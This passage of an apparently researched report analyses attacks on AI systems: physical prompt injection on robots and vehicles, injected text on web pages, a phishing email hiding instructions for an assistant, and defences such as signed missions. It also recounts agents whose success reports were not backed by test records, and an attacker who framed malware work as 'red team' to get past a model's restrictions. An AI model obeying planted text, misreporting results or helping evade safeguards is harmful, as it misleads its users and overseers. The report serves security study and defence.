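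These are the best results for each task, so they indicate what a prepared attacker, rather than a casual one, can achieve. The researchers call the attack black-box, but the attacker knows the robot's task and standing instructions and can test signs on the same model beforehand. Someone trying to stop an unfamiliar delivery robot would know less.

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, tested an attacker who doesn't know the user's request and can't try the attack on the deployed system. The attacker selects texts in advance that models in general reliably read and obey, then looks for a place in the scene where the model is likely to pay attention to them. The attack succeeded 70% to 98% of the time across ten models in simulated environments. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, the success rate stayed above 80% despite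 changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur.

They also found that models are more likely to follow text that addresses them by name. If a robot introduces itself to the public, an attacker can put that name on a sign.

An attack in this study could count as successful if it caused a wrong answer or a wrong plan, even without a dangerous movement. Ling and colleagues note that vision-language models are still too slow for most safety-critical control of cars, where developers mainly use them to describe the scene or explain a decision. For now, the danger is probably greater for slow robots and drones that wait for the model before they act.

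### When one robot's input misleads the team

Several robots may share one language model that plans for all of them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied such a team in a simulated kitchen. The robots had ordinary jobs, such as putting food in the fridge. The attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg or, in a longer attack, to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door.

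The researchers tried five wordings of the command: a plain order, a supposed system override, a notice that the mug and egg were contaminated, a claim that the fridge was leaking and so the food should go in the bin, and an imitation of the robots' own command format.

Nagaraja and colleagues' system had no software for reading text in images, so they added the attacker's words directly to the list of things a robot had observed. Their experiment therefore tests only whether a model obeys the words, while CHAI also tests whether it can read them. They call their success rates an upper bound because a real robot would sometimes misread the text. That is true for the texts they used, but an attacker who optimised the wording, as Burbano and colleagues did, might do better.

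The study's main contribution is showing how an attack spreads between robots. The planning model received all the robots' observations in one prompt and chose each robot's action, so text in one robot's observations could change what the others did. Giving each robot a separate call to the model reduced the attacker's success but did not eliminate it. The experiments used only one small model, GPT-4o-mini, with five runs per attack condition, so the direction of these results is more reliable than the exact rates.

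### Checks outside the vision model

Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that adversarial training often gives vision models no guarantee. Designers therefore also need checks that don't depend on the model being right every time.

A car can compare what it sees with a map, so a missing stop sign matters less because the map still shows it. However, a map won't include a temporary sign at roadworks. Carmakers may not be doing this comparison widely. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition and found no mention of any source other than cameras for 12.

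Software can also look for objects that behave implausibly, such as a sign that changes type from frame to frame or stands in the middle of a field. This exploits the difficulty of fooling every frame. The SLAP attack projects its pattern only in short bursts, which helps it avoid such detectors.

Sign memory already defends against attacks that hide signs, but it also helps attacks that use fake ones. A designer could limit this help by requiring several clear detections before the car stores a sign. A hiding attack could then succeed without working in every frame, so the designer has to decide which error is worse. Missing a stop sign may lead to a collision at a junction, while braking for a false one may cause a collision from behind.

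Khan, Islam and Hasan found that 16 of the 48 studies they reviewed recommended combining sensors as a defence, usually without testing whether this would stop the attack.

For robots that take written instructions, software outside the model can limit what a sign can change. In *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026), an operator approves and digitally signs a mission that specifies the robot, the object, the destination, the permitted area and the time. The language model proposes actions, and ordinary software compares each one with the signed mission. A separate check tests whether the action is physically safe. The robot can use text from its camera to learn about an obstacle, but not to change its destination.

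The second check alone would miss many attacks. Suppose a hospital robot is taking medicine to nurse station 101 but follows an instruction on a wall notice to deliver it to station 103. The new route is safe, but the medicine goes to the wrong place. In 240 trials, two language models followed the attacker's change of plan 109 times, and the mission check rejected all 109 resulting actions. Chepuri and Srivastava call these results preliminary.

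Perfect rejection is not very surprising, because the software is designed to refuse anything outside the signed mission. Genuine notices are harder to handle. The robot would need a person to approve the new destination, and an attacker who posts enough false notices could keep it waiting. The mission check also can't stop a harmful action that the mission permits. A car's mission allows it to drive on, so the "Proceed" sign would pass the mission check. Protecting the pedestrians would then depend on a safety check that detects them without relying on the deceived model.

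### Malicious use on public roads

The attacks described here are all experiments by researchers, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using an optimised pattern to make a car crash. Khan, Islam and Hasan cite 617 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US road safety regulator between July 2021 and May 2024 to show that accidents have increased as such vehicles spread, not to count attacks. Gupta and Passerone mention two well-known fatal accidents, involving a Tesla in Florida and an Uber test car in Arizona, but nobody had tampered with the scene in either case.

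In San Francisco in 2023, activists used a simpler method to stop robotaxis, placing traffic cones on their bonnets. They needed no knowledge of the model, and the method worked because stopping is a sensible response to blocked sensors. Someone who wants to cause a collision can also remove or cover a stop sign, which endangers human drivers too. An optimised pattern mainly helps an attacker who wants to affect automated vehicles without people nearby noticing.

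The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. A driver whose dashboard fails to show a speed limit is unlikely to report it, and an attacker can remove the sticker or poster afterwards. Investigators would need the car's stored camera images to tell an attack from an ordinary recognition error.

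## Does adding AI make a system less secure overall?

The argument that it does rests on four premises:

1. The AI component takes input that an attacker can write.
2. The attacker can find inputs that mislead it at a bearable cost.
3. The system acts on the component's output without an independent check.
4. The developers cannot fully patch the flaw.

If all four premises hold, the AI component gives attackers a way in that stays open. The system isn't necessarily less secure overall, because the component may stop more attacks than it lets through, and attackers may have easier ways to get what they want. The premises also fit some systems better than others.

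### How well the premises fit each system

For malware detectors, the premise about input is the strongest, because the attacker writes the whole file. The premise that nothing checks the output is usually the weakest. Most scanners combine a model with signatures and other methods, which may still catch a file that fools the model. Gmail's scanner was an exception because its model decided which other scanners would see the file.

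For vehicles, the best supported premise is that no full patch exists. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year, and defeated seven. Some only made the gradient useless to an attacker, without removing the inputs that fool the model. The weakest premise is that attacks take little effort. A pattern has to keep working as the car approaches, and only two of the 30 combinations that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars succeeded.

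The premise about input holds for assistants by design, because people want them to read mail and web pages that strangers wrote. The premise about patching holds nearly as well, because a language model reads instructions and outside data as one sequence of text. Products differ most in whether anything checks the output. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a Forcepoint researcher calls a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarise. An assistant that pays bills in the background is riskier.

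### Comparing the model with what it replaces

A mail provider that removes its AI component has to go back to older methods, which also miss malware. The fair test is therefore the total number of misses with and without the model. Let a be the share of malicious files that attackers have altered to get past the scanner. If the scanner misses a share m of ordinary malware and a share e of altered malware, its total share of misses is

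(1 − a) · m + a · e

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 malicious files arrive each day. The old rules miss 10% of ordinary malware. The AI scanner misses 3% of ordinary malware but 80% of altered files. The table shows how many files get through each day. In the second column, altering a file doesn't help it get past the old rules. In the third, attackers can also tailor files to the old rules, which then miss 60% of the altered ones.

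| Share of files altered | Old rules, attackers can't adapt | Old rules, attackers can adapt | AI scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| 10% | 100 | 150 | 107 |
| 20% | 100 | 200 | 184 |
| 40% | 100 | 300 | 338 |

The AI scanner does worse than the old rules once attackers alter about 9% of malicious files, assuming they can't adapt to the old rules. If they can, the threshold rises to about 26%.

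Attackers adapt to older filters. Cyber Daily's *Barracuda warns of AI-era resurgence in ‘text salting’ phishing attacks* (2026) reports more than a million phishing attacks that fill an email with harmless text hidden from the recipient but visible to the scanner. Spammers have long used this trick, and it works against both traditional filters and AI. The Cylance bypass similarly added harmless strings to a file to evade detection.

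Counting misses also weights them all equally. A miss that an attacker caused deliberately probably does more harm on average, because the attacker chose the malware and often the target. An operator who worries mainly about targeted attacks should therefore give e more weight than its share of the files.

Adding a model to the old rules is safer than replacing the rules with a model. If the scanner blocks any file that either method flags, malware has to get past both, so the number of misses can't rise. But the scanner also blocks every harmless file that either method flags by mistake. The guarantee on misses fails if the model can overrule the old rules or decide which files they examine.

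The alternative to an autonomous vehicle is a human driver, who also misses signs but is unlikely to be fooled by a pattern optimised for a model. No one has reliable figures for how often attackers alter road scenes to fool cars, but such attacks seem to be close to nonexistent, since there is no publicly confirmed crash caused by an optimised pattern. As long as they remain that rare, a car's safety depends almost entirely on how often it makes ordinary mistakes.

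An assistant mostly saves time and does not replace a security measure, so it prevents few ordinary security failures. It may warn its user about a suspicious message, but EchoLeak could not have happened to someone who read their email without an assistant. Giving an assistant access to private data and the power to act on text from strangers almost certainly makes a system less secure, which users accept for convenience.

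### The case that real attackers guess

At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper that grew out of the discussions there, argues that attackers defeat machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that practitioners have therefore not made defences against adversarial inputs a priority.

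Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial inputs or gradients. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing website detector, a deep learning model. In July 2022, the model could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. The researchers found that the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks.

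A second case study describes Facebook's multilayered spam detection. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending many queries. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. A spammer has to get past all the layers and gets little feedback, because the verdict draws on several of them and comes with a delay. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues likewise object in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation when it is part of a larger system.

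The third case study is a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the winners were the last to submit a solution, and the third-placed team was the first. Counting queries, the usual measure of an attack's effort, would miss any extra time the winners took.

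Apruzzese and colleagues found that researchers rarely consider the money and human effort involved in attacks on machine learning. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 dealt with such attacks. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) supports the thesis for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. An outsider can't see such a model's gradients and usually can't query it, so simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical than gradient-based attacks.

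Apruzzese and colleagues admit they cannot yet prove their claim. Someone who receives a malicious file can seldom tell whether its author used gradients, and a database of public incidents contains only what people noticed and reported. Nasr and colleagues also reply that an attacker could test random changes to a file, keep the best ones, and otherwise do what Nasr's team did against Gmail's model.

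Even if the claim is true, it does little to refute the four-premise argument, which requires only that attackers can find misleading inputs with manageable effort. If decades-old tricks can confuse a modern detector, the effort is small. The objection is stronger when applied to the whole system, because an attacker who has to get past several layers may find it easier to steal a password or trick an employee over the phone.

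Some of the easier attacks are possible only because a company has added AI. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers, that left about 300,000 servers leaking prompts and keys. Attackers don't have to mislead a model to exploit this flaw, and they didn't have to in the ClawHub campaign, in which users installed the malware themselves.

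### A dozen agents testing malware

In May 2026 the security company Sophos noticed an unfamiliar device registered in a customer's account. Alerts showed that malicious files were coming from a folder named "test". According to Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, the device belonged to someone using AI to develop malware and test it against endpoint detection and response (EDR) products. These products watch what programs do on a computer and combine learned models with other methods.

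The attacker worked in Cursor, a commercial programming tool, with about 12 AI agents. An agent running Claude Opus 4.5 set the rules for the others. Another tested the malware, and the rest did jobs such as writing documentation and setting up virtual machines. The agents also read published security research, reproduced its attack techniques in the lab and reported the results. The attacker called the project a framework for "red team" work, meaning authorised security testing, probably to get around Claude's restrictions on writing malware.

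The operation produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 techniques. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) estimates that the operation did weeks of work in days. The agents first reported that most attempts failed, and later that nearly all succeeded. Sophos found that the recorded test results did not necessarily support the later claim and couldn't explain the discrepancy.

Sophos also describes the tests in two ways. In the report's opening letter, it names three products, from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft, each on its own virtual machine. In the technical account, it lists one machine with the Sophos product, one with CrowdStrike's and a control machine with no EDR product. Windows Server normally includes Microsoft's antivirus software, so the control machine may have been the Microsoft test, but Sophos doesn't say so.

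This case involved real harm, because Sophos linked the operator to ransomware and data theft. Sophos doesn't say how many victims there were or show that the intrusions would have failed without the agents' work. A person directed the project and reviewed the results, and Sophos found no AI inside the finished malware. Sophos also sells one of the products under attack and has used the case in its marketing, where it presents the case as one of the first provable examples of attackers actively using AI to drive their operations (Sophos, 2026).

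The case also provides little evidence about models in particular, because the agents looked for anything that would get past the whole product, and Sophos doesn't report how many of the techniques exploited a learned model. It is evidence that trial and error has become easier.

### Injected instructions on the web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) measured how often web pages contain instructions for language models. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for 3,963 telltale phrases, then excluded articles and tutorials about prompt injection. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected devices, for a total of 15,387 injections.

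Many of the injections were not attacks on users. The table shows their main aims. Some injections had more than one aim, so the numbers add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI bots | 3,096 |
| Replacing the model's task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
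| Promoting a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Site operators themselves had placed about 80% of the injections found in the web archive. Even the disruptive injections often seem aimed at companies that collect data from websites. Nine of the 13 attempts at theft were only requests for the model to reveal its standing instructions.

The researchers then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these injections, with each page in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text. Commercial models whose parameters are not public followed it in 0.6% of runs. Plain text was the riskiest format, probably because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden from human readers. Some models failed to process the longer formats, which also lowered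 the injections' success rate.

Khodayari and colleagues conclude that injection on web pages is "not yet a dominant threat" but deserves attention. Their count is a minimum, because the search relied on known phrases and missed most content behind a login. It could also have missed malicious sites that show their injections only to AI agents. The experiment measured summaries, so it doesn't show what an agent with tools would have done.

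Check Point Research, whose parent company sells AI security products, cites the same study as evidence that these attacks have moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use". It calls all of the roughly 15,300 injections payloads, though it acknowledges that publishers and marketers wrote some of them. It also reports that its detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to almost 1% of the traffic it observed. The rise may reflect more attacks, but a detection doesn't confirm that an attack took place or succeeded.

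In its own scan, published in April 2026, Google found mostly pranks, experiments and attempts to influence search results. The "malicious" category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the underlying number, and the attempts it found were unsophisticated. Google has an interest in reassuring users because it makes Gemini, while security vendors have an interest in alarming them.

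Unit 42 found a scam page with hidden text telling AI systems that review advertisements to approve the page, according to Proofpoint, an email security company. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) reports that criminals were advertising subscriptions to injection tools from about $150 a month. The advertisements show that sellers expect buyers, but not that the tools work.

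### A phishing email with two readers

On 7 October 2026 Barracuda, another email security company, described a phishing email written for both a person and their AI assistant. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it looked like internal mail, with the same address for sender and recipient. It came from a public-sector domain, which helped it pass filters based on sender reputation.

The email had a password-protected attachment and included the password, so the recipient could open the file but scanners could not. It also contained a hidden instruction for the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the instruction could make the assistant's summary present it as legitimate or urgent, and so lead the recipient back to the attachment.

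The sample is good evidence of an attempt, but it does not establish any harm. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the account mentions no assistant that obeyed or person who lost anything. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) also advertises the company's email protection as able to adapt to prompt injection, so the company has a commercial interest in reporting the threat.

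The email still weakens the argument that attackers will prefer easier routes, because its sender didn't have to choose between ordinary phishing and an attack on the assistant. Adding a few hidden sentences to the phishing email took almost no extra effort, so they were worth including even if they rarely worked.

### What automated search changes

Attacks have relied heavily on human effort, as the phishing contest showed, and agents can now do some of that work. The Sophos case and MemGhost, the tool that writes emails to corrupt an assistant's memory, are examples. Google expects more and better injection attacks because agents can do this work and because more capable assistants are more valuable targets.

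But automation makes other attacks cheaper too, and an attacker normally picks the cheapest one that works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phishing campaign costs $500 and getting malware past a detector's model costs $5,000. If AI cuts both costs by 90%, phishing is still ten times cheaper. The attacker would switch only if the cost of evading the model fell much faster than the cost of phishing.

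That is most likely where an attacker can test many inputs quickly and in private. Someone with a copy of a detector can let agents try changes all night. An assistant's exact setup is harder to copy, but an attacker can practise on a similar one, as MemGhost did. Automation helps attackers least with vehicles, because they can optimise a pattern in simulation but still have to print it, put it up and test it on a real car.

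Criminals disagree about how useful AI is. Sophos found forum users who dismissed it and others who feared losing programming work to it. Check Point Research reports that criminals lost interest in chatbots sold for crime because they worked poorly. The administrator of one ransomware group built a management tool in three days with AI's help, but warned the others that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

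Defenders can use the same automation, but it helps them more at some stages than at others. A developer can automate adversarial training, but McFadden and colleagues found that it protected poorly against changes the developer hadn't tried. Darktrace, a security company, reports in *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026) that its AI email product flagged an injection in a message with no malware or malicious links. But Darktrace was testing its own product, and one caught message can't show how many harmless ones the product would flag. Those false alarms matter because a defender who blocks a thousand harmless emails will lose customers, and attackers face no similar penalty for failed attempts.

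Sophos reports that AI can reduce hours of investigation to minutes when an attack follows a known pattern, but it still relies on specialised detection systems to find one threat among billions of events. Companies also need time to install updates, however quickly developers write them. In June 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, cut the deadline for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. That month, attackers exploited one flaw within 24 hours of someone publishing code that showed how.

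Vendors have one advantage over an attacker who tests malware on their products: many products report what they find to the vendor. Sophos discovered the lab when its software raised alerts about the test files. An attacker can prevent this by disconnecting the test machine from the internet, but then can't see how the parts of the product that run on the vendor's servers would respond.
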